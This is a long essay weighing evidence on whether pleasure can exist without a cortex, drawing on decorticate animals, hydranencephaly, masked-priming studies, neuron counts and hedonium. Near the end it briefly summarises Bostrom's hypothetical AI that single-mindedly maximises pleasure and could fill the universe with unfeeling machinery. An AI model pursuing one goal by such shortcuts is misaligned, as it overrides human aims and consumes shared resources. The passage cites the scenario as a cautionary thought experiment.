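- **Higher-order theories** hold that a state is conscious only if the creature is in some way aware of being in it. They usually assign this awareness to the prefrontal cortex. In 2017 the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown applied the idea to emotion. They argued that subcortical circuits don't produce feelings directly but supply unconscious signals to a cortical network, which puts the feeling together.

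LeDoux and Brown challenge Panksepp most directly, because they accept that old circuits deep in the brain organise emotional behaviour. On their view, a decorticate rat could keep all those circuits but lose the network that turns the circuits' signals into a feeling.

But at their core, these theories describe functions, such as spreading information widely or monitoring one's own states, and they involve the cortex only because it performs those functions in people. Michel himself attributes consciousness to birds, which have no mammalian cortex, because another part of their forebrain performs similar functions. By the same standard, a midbrain that performed them would also support consciousness. Merker's evidence that the midbrain combines needs, targets and actions is relevant, but it doesn't show that the midbrain broadcasts information as widely as a global workspace would, or that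 it monitors its own states.

The evidence about location comes largely from comparing brain activity when people see something with activity when they miss it. Such comparisons can mislead. Freeman and his co-authors give an extreme example in which people miss a picture because their eyes are closed. The difference in brain activity would then include every stage of visual processing, conscious or not.

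Some common methods also favour the cortex. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, reports that two of the main techniques that record from outside the skull are relatively insensitive to activity deep in the brain. It also reports that researchers still disagree about whether the activity responsible for conscious perception includes the prefrontal cortex.

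The best studies keep people's performance equal and change only what they report seeing. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found two conditions in which people were almost equally good at telling a square from a diamond but reported seeing the shape at different rates. Only one area, in the prefrontal cortex, showed activity that varied with this difference. This is much better evidence for a cortical theory than a comparison of seen and unseen pictures. Still, it concerns faint shapes, and the participants had a working brainstem. Someone who thinks the brainstem makes vision conscious could say that the prefrontal cortex influences what reaches the brainstem.

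### A hidden smile and a sweet drink

Blindsight concerns vision, so the view that felt pleasure requires a cortex also needs evidence that people can have pleasure reactions they don't feel. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger looked for such evidence in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (2005). In their first study, 39 students judged whether neutral faces were male or female. Just before each face, another appeared for 16 milliseconds. These hidden faces were neutral in the first eight trials. In the next eight, each student was shown only happy, only neutral or only angry ones.

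The students then poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they wanted. They also rated their mood and arousal, some before the drink and some after it. The hidden faces had a large effect on thirsty students:

| Hidden faces | Amount poured | Amount drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml |

These figures are statistical estimates for someone well above average in thirst. Students who weren't thirsty showed no reliable effect. Mood ratings didn't follow the faces at any level of thirst. Thirsty students rated their mood slightly lower after happy faces than after angry ones, but the difference could easily be chance. The hidden faces had no effect later in the session, when each student saw faces with the opposite expression.

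In a second study, 29 students took a single sip and then rated the drink. Among those who rated it straight away, thirsty students would pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted to drink more after happy faces. A questionnaire with 20 mood words again showed no clear change.

Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, had already used such experiments to argue for unconscious "liking", but wanting seems to describe the results better. The hidden faces changed how much students drank, how much more they wanted and what they would pay, but neither study found that the faces changed how delicious the drink seemed to them. Winkielman and colleagues explain the effect as a change in the drink's "incentive value", which is close to what Berridge elsewhere calls wanting.

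They could reply that the students unconsciously liked the smiles, and that this reaction made the drink more attractive. To support that, researchers would need to measure the reaction to the smiles separately. An earlier experiment recorded people's facial muscle activity and found more frowning after hidden angry faces than after hidden happy ones. Doing the same during the drink experiment would show whether the students who smiled slightly also drank more.

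The students also had some awareness of the effect. In the second study, they said they wanted more of the drink. Their feeling about this drink may have changed while their general mood stayed the same.

#### Did the finding hold up?

In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) tested 50 students. Half saw emotional faces for 10 milliseconds, and half saw them for 200, long enough to see them clearly. Students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and the effect was again strongest in thirsty students. Mood ratings didn't change. The effect on pouring was too weak to be statistically reliable, and happy words, if anything, made thirsty students drink less. In a second experiment with 48 students, half saw pictures and half saw words. Those who saw pictures drank more after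 pleasant ones than after unpleasant ones, but this time thirst made no difference.

This supports the basic effect on drinking, though it comes from the same laboratory. It also raises a problem for the claim that hidden faces cause an *unfelt* reaction. The visible faces didn't change mood ratings either, so perhaps a few smiling strangers affect people's feelings too slightly to show up on such a scale, whether or not people notice the smiles. Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion about feelings "very tentative" and say it would take much larger samples to support it.

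#### Unfelt or just unreported?

Panksepp thought that emotions had to be conscious. The psychologist Howard Shevrin disagreed, so they designed an experiment together to test this. In *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* (2012), Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues first criticise the drink studies. Winkielman's group had checked whether students could see the hidden faces by asking them to pick the right one from a pair, and the students did no better than chance. But both faces in a pair had the same expression, so the test didn't show whether students could detect the expression itself. In an earlier study with similar exposures, people could often tell which expression they had just seen.

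The students may have seen the smiles faintly, and a faintly seen smile could easily cause a faint feeling that nobody notices or mentions, though this wouldn't prove that they felt anything. Shevrin and Panksepp compare such a feeling to realising at a party, a moment late, that you had been hearing a remark in a nearby conversation, and so had experienced it before you paid attention to it.

They then showed people pleasant and unpleasant words so briefly that nobody could tell whether a word had appeared. The words changed how powerful people felt, but not how pleasant they felt, and only when the words switched between pleasant and unpleasant. After pleasant words, ratings of power were 1 centimetre higher on the scale in the first experiment and 0.7 centimetres higher in the second.

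Shevrin could interpret this result as an unconscious pleasant reaction that surfaced as a sense of power, while Panksepp could argue that the words worked as unconscious information and that the only emotion was the conscious one. The result is weak evidence for either view because the effect was modest and depended on the order of the words.

The review of recordings inside the brain includes a study of three patients in whom the emotional meaning of words they weren't aware of seeing changed activity in the amygdala after almost a second. That is long enough for the cortex to have processed the words first. Unconscious emotional reactions in healthy people may therefore depend on the cortex too, so they can't show that a brainstem working alone would be unconscious.

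### Does a feeling have to be felt?

Solms rejects the comparison with blindsight because he thinks vision can be unconscious but feelings can't. The grandmother who wrote to Piccinini made the same point when she asked how emotion could exist without consciousness. By her account, the child she had raised learned to colour, show love and say two words.

Solms's claim is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. It also leaves open whether a decorticate rat has a feeling or only a process that makes it lick its lips at sugar.

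Panksepp makes a stronger claim that evidence could refute. He says that emotions signal what is good or bad for an animal, and that they couldn't reliably guide its behaviour if they were unconscious. To show this empirically, researchers would have to look for states that serve all the functions of an emotion and find that people always feel them. The drink experiments are a reasonable attempt to find an exception. They don't clearly succeed, but they show what one might look like.

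A more convincing exception would be a person who reliably smiled at sugar, chose it over water and worked to get more, yet sincerely said it gave them no pleasure, even when asked to focus on the taste. This would be the pleasure equivalent of blindsight. One such case would refute Panksepp's claim, but Solms could still say that the person had no *feeling* of pleasure, which makes his version so hard to test.

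*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* objects to defining emotion as a feeling because that definition leaves out reactions that can be measured in behaviour. Definitions of consciousness need the same caution. If a theorist defines consciousness as information that someone can report or reflect on, a child who can do neither is unconscious by definition, and observing the child can't show otherwise.

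### Dogs, babies and children with hydranencephaly

After spending time with children who have hydranencephaly, Solms also argued that they aren't zombies on "exactly the same evidence that your dog and your cat are not zombies". Most people who see a dog greet its owner assume that it is happy, without needing a theory of consciousness. Solms thinks it would be inconsistent to doubt that a child who greets her mother in a similar way is happy.

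With the dog, however, we also know that its brain resembles ours, cortex included, and that both brains evolved from the same ancestral one. Michel can therefore attribute feelings to the dog and doubt that the child has any without contradicting himself, but his position depends on whether he has good reason to give the cortex so much weight.

Dogs have both a cortex and a brainstem like ours, so their resemblance to us can't settle whether feeling depends on the cortex or the brainstem. Michel's independent reason for emphasising the cortex comes mainly from vision. If that evidence also holds for pleasure, the missing cortex is an important difference between the child and the dog. If feelings arise in some other way, the child still resembles us in most relevant respects. A shared cortex therefore makes us more confident that dogs have feelings, but it doesn't show that children without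 one feel nothing.

Newborn babies are a closer comparison. Their cortex is immature, and they can't tell anyone what they feel. A parent who judges from a newborn's face that it enjoys sugar is relying on an expression that the babies with anencephaly Steiner studied also made. The parent could point out that the newborn has a cortex, but then the expression would no longer be a reason to attribute pleasure without evidence of what the baby's brain is doing.

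Freeman and his co-authors suggest that if many vertebrates have conscious perception, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. Since the forebrains of birds and mammals have developed very differently, older brain structures might be responsible for it. This would be a good argument if we knew that mammals, birds and fish are all conscious, but Michel denies that fish are. If only birds and mammals are conscious, consciousness could have evolved twice.

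### Awake, responsive or feeling

Critics of Merker also say he conflates different kinds of consciousness. Coenen argues in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007) that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but that experience and perception seem to require the thalamus and cortex working together. Merker's "cortex" includes most of the thalamus, so in his terms Coenen's view is that experience seems to require a cortex.

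Coenen is right that being awake isn't enough to show experience, since people in a vegetative state are awake too. But Merker bases his case on more than wakefulness. During what look like absence seizures, the children stay awake but stop responding, so their ordinary behaviour involves more than being awake. This doesn't settle whether it also involves experience.

Piccinini's reply to Merker separates "creature consciousness" from phenomenal consciousness. The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* describes creature consciousness as having a sleep–wake cycle, responding appropriately to some things, and expressing emotions and preferences. It calls the evidence for this in children with hydranencephaly "overwhelming". Phenomenal consciousness is harder to establish because the children can't describe what it is like to be them.

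The post proposes checking whether the children have distinct REM and non-REM sleep, which would count as evidence of experience. People have many of their most vivid dreams in REM sleep, when their eyes move rapidly under closed lids. The mother of an eight-year-old girl with the condition wrote that her daughter's eyes often moved rapidly while she slept.

Looking for REM sleep in these children is unlikely to settle whether they feel anything. The brainstem produces the outward signs of REM sleep, so a child whose brainstem worked normally might show them with or without dreams. Nigel Pedersen, a commenter, pointed out that such a child's EEG would probably be very abnormal. He thought the burden of proof still lay with those who believed the children had experiences. A REM cycle would show that part of the brainstem was working, which would be useful to know about a child who seemed unresponsive.

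### People who can describe what they lost

People who have lost part of the cortex but can still talk offer better evidence than sleep does. The neuroscientist A. D. Craig gave the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals about the state of the body, a central role in human feeling. If feeling required the insula, a person who lost it on both sides should feel nothing.

*The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* quotes Damasio's interview with a patient who had completely lost the insula on both sides to a viral infection. The patient said he had a sense of self. When asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there, he answered, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." In 2013 Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel reported that feelings had survived in a patient with the same kind of damage.

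The damage was more extensive in a man known as patient R, affecting the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) on both sides of the brain. He was still aware of himself, as Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues report in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* (2012). Self-awareness isn't the same as pleasure, but his would be hard to explain with higher-order theories that rely on these areas.

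Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues report in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015) that the emotional side of pain survived in a patient with damage to the amygdala, insula and anterior cingulate. This counts against the idea that pain can be unpleasant only if these three structures are intact.

Solms and Panksepp admit that the insula case refutes only the theory that feeling depends on the insula. All of these people, like Penfield and Jasper's patients, kept large areas of cortex, so their cases can show that feeling doesn't depend on particular areas of cortex, but not that a person could feel without any cortex.

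Damage near the insula can also remove part of a feeling. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes pain asymbolia, a condition with about 30 reported cases. In 1928 Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but didn't find painful stimuli unpleasant. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues reported six people who still recognised pain but showed very little emotional reaction to it. The damage often included the insula and neighbouring parts of the parietal lobe.

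Patients with pain asymbolia lose the unpleasantness of pain but keep much of the sensation. This is some of the best evidence that the cortex matters for valence, but it also fits the subcortical view. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that the damage disconnects the amygdala from areas of cortex that process touch. The unpleasantness might then arise below the cortex, in structures that no longer receive signals from those areas.

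Cases of partial damage can't settle whether the cortex produces feelings. If a feeling survives, the remaining cortex may produce it, and if it disappears, the lost cortex may only have passed on a signal. People who have lost the entire cortex would be better evidence, but they can't tell us what they feel.

### Tests that could change minds

Freeman and Michel disagree about where consciousness arises, but both think transcranial focused ultrasound might help researchers investigate the question. It sends pressure waves through the skull and concentrates them on a small target, where they can increase or reduce the activity of nerve cells. Unlike an implanted electrode, it doesn't require surgery, so researchers could use it in healthy people who can describe its effects. Other groups have already aimed it at the nucleus accumbens and parts of the thalamus.

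The smallest area ultrasound can target is roughly one wavelength across. Sound travels through the brain at about 1,500 metres a second, so at 500,000 cycles a second the wavelength is 3 millimetres. In practice, the affected area can be tens of millimetres long, and the skull can distort the beam. This is a serious problem for testing Merker's theory, because the whole midbrain is only about two centimetres long. Researchers also can't yet reliably predict which settings will excite a region and which will quieten it.

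Michel's own test would try to restore lost pain by stimulating the subcortex. A related test, in people with pain asymbolia, would try to restore unpleasantness. If stimulating a deep site made a pinprick unpleasant to them again, their capacity to feel unpleasantness must have survived the damage. But the stimulation might work by activating healthy cortex elsewhere, so researchers would need to record from the rest of the cortex and suppress any areas that became more active.

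Testing pleasure would be kinder. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala has made some patients feel joy, although Freeman and his co-authors suspect that many of the sensations it causes arise in regions that receive the amygdala's signals. They propose using ultrasound to suppress those regions one at a time. Suppose a patient reported joy whenever the current was on. If the joy stayed the same when the insula, orbitofrontal cortex and prefrontal cortex were suppressed in turn, but disappeared when a small part of the midbrain was suppressed and the patient stayed alert, Michel's side would find the result hard to explain, just as Solms would the opposite result.

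A second experiment could test whether pleasure has an equivalent of blindsight. Volunteers would taste sugar while researchers filmed their faces, recorded their choices and asked how much they enjoyed it. The researchers would use ultrasound to suppress the prefrontal cortex in some sessions and a sham treatment in others. If people kept smiling at the sugar and choosing it but said they no longer enjoyed it, this would be the strongest evidence yet that liking reactions can occur without felt pleasure.

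Subcorticalists would then have to argue that the volunteers still felt the pleasure and had lost only the ability to notice it. Freeman and his co-authors discuss a similar problem in vision, where prefrontal activity may reflect reporting an experience rather than the experience itself. Researchers could test this by asking the volunteers about other sensations in the same session. If they could still say how warm or salty a drink was but reported no pleasure from sugar, a general failure to notice or report experience would be an unlikely explanation.

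## Does feeling good or bad need less machinery than thinking?

If a decorticate rat enjoys a play fight and a child with hydranencephaly enjoys her mother's voice, then pleasure can exist without the cortex, whereas language and abstract thought apparently can't, at least in people. Whether feeling good therefore takes less machinery than thinking depends on what counts as machinery and on which pleasures we compare with which thoughts.

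"Machinery" could mean how many neurons (nerve cells) a capacity needs, how much energy they use, or how complex their organisation is, meaning how many kinds of part there are and how precisely they must connect. These measures can rank capacities differently, since one capacity could need fewer neurons than another but a more complex organisation.

### Counting neurons

The brains of adult men contain about 86 billion neurons, according to *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009). Herculano-Houzel's laboratory reached this total by turning brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting those that belong to neurons. Textbooks had long given a figure of 100 billion, but she found no direct count behind it. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) adds a combined figure for the striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem.

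| Part of the human brain | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem | 0.69 billion | 0.8% | 8% |

The last row is close to what a decorticate animal keeps besides its cerebellum. The cortex figures include white matter and the hippocampus, though many decorticate animals kept the hippocampus.

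The number of neurons in the human cortex is uncertain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages from 10.2 to 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100 percent or more. Even the lowest average would give the cortex about 15 times as many neurons as the parts in the last row. Estimates for whales disagree far more. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) report in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* that one counting method gave whales more cortical neurons than people have, while another predicted no more than a few billion.

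A rat has about 200 million neurons, almost 70 percent of them in the cerebellum. Rodents and rabbits average about 2.1 neurons in the cortex for every one in the striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem, compared with about 24 in humans. If the rat is typical of its group, it has roughly 35 to 40 million neurons in the cortex and 15 to 20 million in the other four structures combined. Not counting the cerebellum and the olfactory bulbs, which process smell, a rat that lost its cortex would therefore lose about two thirds of its neurons, and a person would lose about 96 percent.

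Herculano-Houzel and colleagues trace the difference to how brains grew during evolution. In rodents with larger brains, the cortex and the lower structures gained neurons at about the same rate, but in primates the cortex gained them much faster. Primates could fit so many into the skull because their cortical neurons stayed small, whereas in other mammals the neurons grew larger as they became more numerous. A brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms if it followed the rodent pattern. The ratio varies widely among primates. The bonnet monkey has 27 cortical neurons for every lower one, which is more than humans have, and the tiny mouse lemur has only two.

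The lower structures in the last row of the table hold less than 1 percent of the human brain's neurons, mainly because the human cortex and cerebellum are so large. These structures still contain more than three times as many neurons as an entire rat brain. If pleasure depends on them in both species, it may well use far more neurons in a person than in a rat, despite using a smaller share of the brain.

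Counting neurons is also a poor way to learn what they contribute. Coppola notes that people born without a cerebellum, which holds most of a typical brain's neurons, still seem to have experiences, although their other abilities vary a good deal. Most neurons may therefore be unnecessary for feeling anything. Having more neurons doesn't guarantee intelligence either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum.

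Herculano-Houzel argues that cognition depends on the absolute number of neurons, particularly in the relevant parts of the cortex. For example, a capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than a capybara, a giant rodent, but about four times as many cortical neurons, and it behaves much more flexibly. Neuron counts are therefore a reasonable, if rough, measure of the machinery for thought. To find a similar measure for pleasure, we would first need to know which species enjoy things more, and behaviour gives no obvious way to rank them.

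### Energy and organisation

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* combines neuron counts with published measurements of glucose and oxygen use in the brains of resting rodents and primates. Energy use per neuron seems to be the same across these species. If so, a species with ten times as many neurons should need about ten times as much energy to run them.

A neuron in the midbrain may use more energy than one in the cortex if it is larger and has more supporting cells. The human cortex has about 23 times as many neurons as the lower structures in the table but weighs only ten times as much, so the lower structures have more than twice as much tissue per neuron. Some of that tissue is glial cells, which support neurons. Herculano-Houzel cites counts of 17 glial cells per neuron in the thalamus and 12 in the ventral pallidum, compared with fewer than two in the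 grey matter of the cortex.

Pleasure produced below the cortex could still use little energy, because there are so few neurons there. Measuring this would mean recording how much energy those structures use during a pleasant experience, then deciding how much of it goes to the pleasure. The second task is harder, since the brainstem also has to keep the animal breathing and awake.

Organisation is harder still to compare. Most of the cortex is a six-layered sheet with the same general plan throughout, so a fairly short description might cover how to build much of it. The brainstem consists of many small clusters with different cells and connections, which might have to be described one by one. By that standard, the brainstem could be more complex than the cortex, despite being smaller. But a description of an adult's cortex would also have to include the connections shaped by experience,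 which could make it far longer. This comparison matters most for Merker, who holds that consciousness depends on how a brain is arranged and not on its size. Without a way to compare organisation, we can't conclude from neuron counts or energy use that pleasure needs simpler machinery than thought.

### Comparing like with like

Loss of the cortex spares many affective reactions but impairs skilled movement and complex learning. This appears to support the idea that valence needs less machinery than cognition. But some cognition also survives, since decorticate rats can learn. Coppola describes a person with hydranencephaly who had no neocortex, according to an autopsy. Doctors had classed the patient as vegetative, yet researchers recorded learning when they used sensory stimulation as a reward.

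A fair comparison sets simple pleasures, such as the taste of sugar, against simple learning rather than against a complicated ability such as writing a legal contract. Simple pleasures and simple learning can both survive without a cortex. Complicated pleasures, such as enjoying a joke or taking pride in one's work, depend on complicated thoughts and probably disappear with them. Much of the apparent difference between feeling and thinking may therefore be a difference between simple and complicated mental abilities.

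Partial injuries show the same problem. Coppola describes an eight-year-old born with almost no frontal lobes who had trouble with attention and abstraction. The child's emotions were relatively normal, but so were language and memory, which are also forms of cognition. The injury impaired abstraction more than emotion, but it did not impair every form of cognition more than emotion.

Decerebrate rats allow a closer comparison. They still accept sugar, but they don't learn to reject a taste that has repeatedly come before illness. If they enjoy the sugar, then enjoying a taste needs less of the brain than learning that it makes you ill. This is the best evidence in the rat experiments that feeling needs less of the brain than thinking does. However, it covers only one kind of learning, and we have to assume that an animal can feel when its hypothalamus no longer communicates with its brainstem.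 Merker's theory doesn't guarantee that it can, because the theory gives the hypothalamus a role in basic consciousness.

### Could someone think but feel nothing good or bad?

Pleasure could survive without complex thought for two reasons. Thought might need all the machinery that pleasure needs and much more, in which case pleasure needs less. Or the two might use largely separate parts of the brain. Removing the cortex would then damage thought and spare pleasure, but this wouldn't show which of them needs less machinery.

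Someone who had lost all ability to feel good or bad but could still think would show that feeling and thought use at least partly separate machinery. We would then have to measure each part. If every injury that destroyed the ability to feel good or bad also destroyed thought, pleasure would look more like a component of thought, or at least something thought depends on.

Anhedonia, a reduced ability to enjoy things or take an interest in them, comes close to being a case of thinking without feeling good or bad. It is common in depression, and people with it can often still hold a conversation or do arithmetic. But depressed people can feel terrible, so they haven't lost all such feeling, and they may also struggle to concentrate. Because the term also covers loss of interest, some people with anhedonia may have lost more wanting than liking. Anhedonia does show that much of a person's pleasure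 can fade while much of their thinking remains.

In pain asymbolia, an injury to the cortex removes the unpleasantness of pain but leaves most thought intact. This is roughly the opposite of what happens in a decorticate rat, and it counts against any simple division in which the subcortex feels and the cortex thinks. But nobody has shown that these patients have lost all good and bad feelings.

The clearest reverse case, in which thought continues without valence, would come from an injury below the cortex. Coppola cites an experiment in which destroying the hypothalamus on both sides greatly reduced or abolished emotional behaviour in macaques, but also made them persistently drowsy. The drowsiness might have caused their lack of emotion and would also have interfered with thinking, so the experiment doesn't provide a reverse case. Damage to the ventral pallidum doesn't either, because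 rats with this damage react to sugar with disgust. If the rats feel these reactions, sugar now feels bad to them instead of good.

There is evidence that injuries below the cortex also impair thinking. Merker describes a long research programme that looked for brain structures whose damage made rats do worse on every test in a varied set of learning tests. These included the basal ganglia, part of the thalamus, the superior colliculus and some areas of the brainstem. Researchers called them a "general learning system". Several of them also belong to the system that, in Merker's theory, makes an animal conscious. He also cites clinical literature on "subcortical dementia", a decline in mental abilities that doctors associate with damage beneath the cortex.

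This overlap gives some support to the view that thinking needs all the machinery of valence plus some of its own. But an injured superior colliculus may impair learning because the animal can't orient towards what it has to learn about, and damage to arousal systems would impair almost any ability. Two capacities can fail together because both depend on a third system, such as arousal, without one being part of the other. The overlap is therefore better evidence that thinking needs the subcortex than that it needs pleasure.

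### An upper limit on what pleasure needs

If a decorticate rat feels pleasure, then pleasure needs no more than that rat has. By the estimate above, it has 15 to 20 million neurons in the structures below the cortex, or somewhat fewer if some have died since the operation, and close to 140 million in its cerebellum. It also has a living body. This sets only an upper limit. The minimum could be just below it or thousands of times lower, and we can't determine which by removing the cortex.

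Studying smaller animals might lower the limit. The smoky shrew has about 6 million neurons in its striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem. If shrews feel pleasure, and it arises in the same structures as in rats, 6 million neurons might be enough, perhaps with help from the cerebellum. But both conditions are assumptions, and an intact shrew also has nearly 10 million neurons in its cortex.

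Further surgery can lower the limit too, but only when the animal keeps the capacity. Losing the capacity doesn't establish a minimum, because the operation may have disabled tissue that could work in other circumstances. Sprague's cats recovered some of their vision after a second injury. Thalamic rats, which lack a cortex and basal ganglia, reject sugar, while decerebrate rats, which have even less working brain, accept it. Someone who tested only the thalamic rats might have concluded that accepting sugar requires more brain than it does.

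The brain that remains after decortication is also complex. It keeps the animal awake, regulates its body, maps the space around it and selects its next action. An engineer trying to reproduce only the pleasure might regard most of these functions as life support, and some of them surely are. For instance, the cells that set the rhythm of breathing may contribute to a rat's enjoyment of sugar only by keeping the rat alive.

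But the brainstem theories don't let us dismiss all of it in this way, because they tie feeling to functions such as choosing actions and regulating bodily needs. If we believe that a decorticate rat feels pleasure because one of these theories is right, we have to count the corresponding functions as part of pleasure's machinery. We could reject the theories and suppose that a much smaller part would be enough, but we would then lose one of the main reasons for thinking that the rat feels anything.

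### What kind of pleasure, how long and how strong?

A creature has valence if it can feel good or bad at all. Creatures with valence may still differ in how many kinds of pleasure they can feel, how long those pleasures last and how strong they are. Pleasure might need little machinery in its simplest form but much more to be as varied or strong as it is in people.

The cortex seems to matter most for the range of feelings a creature can have. Merker illustrates levels of experience with a scale from Indian tradition, which runs from the bare experience of "this" to the awareness that I am the one affected by it. On his account, a creature at the bottom of the scale is already conscious. It could enjoy warmth without being able to enjoy the thought of itself as someone who owns a warm house.

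If the surviving reactions are felt, rats without a cortex can enjoy at least food and play. Their range of pleasures may still be narrower than normal. Coppola reports that decorticate kittens were indistinguishable from other kittens in their first month but later differed from them more and more, mostly in their social behaviour. The cortex may become important as social life gets more complicated. The reported loss of joy in animals decorticated as adults suggests the same, though less clearly.

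The evidence on how long pleasure lasts is weaker. Taste reactions last seconds, and a play session lasts minutes. Most caregivers of children with hydranencephaly who described their child's general mood chose "happy", which suggests something more lasting. But they were summarizing months or years of observation, and a child who often smiles briefly might get the same description as one who stays contented all afternoon. People can also prolong a pleasure by looking forward to it and remembering it. A creature that couldn't do so might enjoy a meal as much as anyone but stop enjoying it as soon as the food was gone.

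Nobody has measured whether pleasure is less intense without a cortex. Counting a decorticate rat's liking reactions wouldn't show this, because removing the cortex impairs control of the tongue, so the rat might lick less even if it enjoyed the sugar just as much. Measuring how hard the rat works for sugar would mix up liking with wanting.

Losing the cortex could make pleasure weaker or stronger. Stimulating certain places in the cortex increases liking reactions in intact rats, so losing those places might weaken pleasure. But the cortex seems to restrain aggression, and it might also restrain some pleasures, which would then be stronger without it. Having fewer neurons would favour weaker pleasure only if more neurons produce a stronger feeling, and neuron counts are no evidence that they do.

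People having one hemisphere removed to treat epilepsy could provide some direct evidence by rating sweet drinks, music and a gentle touch before the operation and again after they recover. Researchers would need to compare them with patients who had smaller operations, since relief from seizures and changes in medication can also affect enjoyment. If the patients who lost a hemisphere gave much lower ratings than the others, that would suggest that the cortex adds to the strength of pleasure. Unchanged ratings would suggest that pleasure doesn't simply get stronger with more cortex, although one hemisphere might be enough for full-strength pleasure.

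## Does the evidence support cheap, minimal structures that feel pleasure?

Some people judge a future by the total amount of pleasure in it. They have strong reason to care how much energy and matter a pleasant experience requires, because both are limited. If each experience required half as much, the same resources could support twice as many. The extreme case is hedonium, hypothetical matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. An older name is "orgasmium", which LessWrong's *Hedonium* describes as a uniform substance with limited consciousness and permanent, supreme bliss.

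The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in the quotation collection *Hedonium*. He imagines an AI whose only goal is pleasure. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't need, and perhaps simulates nothing except reward circuitry. The AI takes whatever shortcuts its definition of pleasure allows, so if the definition is wrong, the AI could fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing. Such a mistake is easy to imagine, because Olds called his electrode sites "pleasure centers", and Berridge later found that stimulating one of them made rats want food without liking it more.

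Many people would reject hedonium even if it worked. Wiktionary quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think we shouldn't kill ourselves to cover the solar system with it and treat that intuition as a reason to reject simple happiness-maximising ethics. Experiments on decorticate rats can't settle that dispute, but they could help show whether hedonium is possible and how few resources it might need.

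### Judging which systems can feel

Two authors have used the subcortical evidence to decide which beings deserve moral concern. Muehlhauser (2017) did so in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). He found the case for requiring a cortex unconvincing. But he thought evidence from children with hydranencephaly could not refute it, because the children can't describe their experience, often have some cortex left, and may have brains that reorganised early. He reports that 88 percent of the caregivers in Aleman and Merker's survey said their child took turns in play, but the survey's figure is 16 percent. The mistake makes the children seem far more socially capable than their caregivers said they were, though his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

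Muehlhauser also discusses a chicken named Mike. In 1945 a Colorado farmer cut off most of Mike's head but left one ear and most of the brainstem. Mike lived for another 18 months on milk, water and small grains, which his keepers dropped into his oesophagus. He reportedly responded to other chickens, tried to crow, and tried to preen himself without a beak. Muehlhauser points out that people can cite Mike as evidence either that a brainstem is enough for consciousness or that an animal can do all this without being conscious.

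Muehlhauser doubts that feeling needs a cortex, but he doesn't conclude that a minimal structure is enough. He is more sympathetic to theories in which a conscious brain must represent some of its own processing, which takes more than simple perception. A brain could do this without a cortex. He thinks mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious, and that insects are unlikely to be.

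Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, asks what precautions we should take while scientists disagree. He lists five positions he thinks deserve to be taken seriously, ranging from the view that feeling needs brain tissue found only in primates to the view that a midbrain, or something with a similar function, is enough. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if it has a realistic chance of feeling on any of these positions and we know enough about it to design precautions.

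He applies this to neural organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Under his "brainstem rule", an organoid of any size becomes a candidate if it acquires a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces a sleep–wake cycle. An artificial equivalent would also count if it registered bodily needs, ranked them, coordinated the responses, and regulated arousal and sleep.

Size matters little in his scheme. He counts bees, which have about a million neurons each, as candidates, but not the organoids of similar size that existed when he wrote, most of which were cortical tissue with no brainstem. According to Muehlhauser, the human gut's nervous system has several times as many neurons as a rat's brain. Few people think the gut feels pleasure.

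Birch's rule supports caution, which requires less evidence than building structures to feel pleasure does. A modest chance that an organoid can suffer may be a good reason to restrict experiments on it, but an equal chance that it can feel pleasure would be a poor reason to devote a large share of the world's resources to making more of them.

### The best case for small and cheap pleasure

If a decorticate rat enjoys a play fight, pleasure doesn't need language, abstract thought or a detailed picture of the world. On Merker's account, it doesn't need self-reflection either. Someone designing a minimal structure to feel pleasure could then leave out all four.

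The remaining structures are old and widely shared. All vertebrates have a periaqueductal gray, and Birch notes that a region in the insect brain has a somewhat similar function. In people, the structures below the cortex contain less than 1 percent of the brain's neurons, and many of those neurons control breathing and body temperature. A designer who didn't need to keep a body alive might remove those neurons too.

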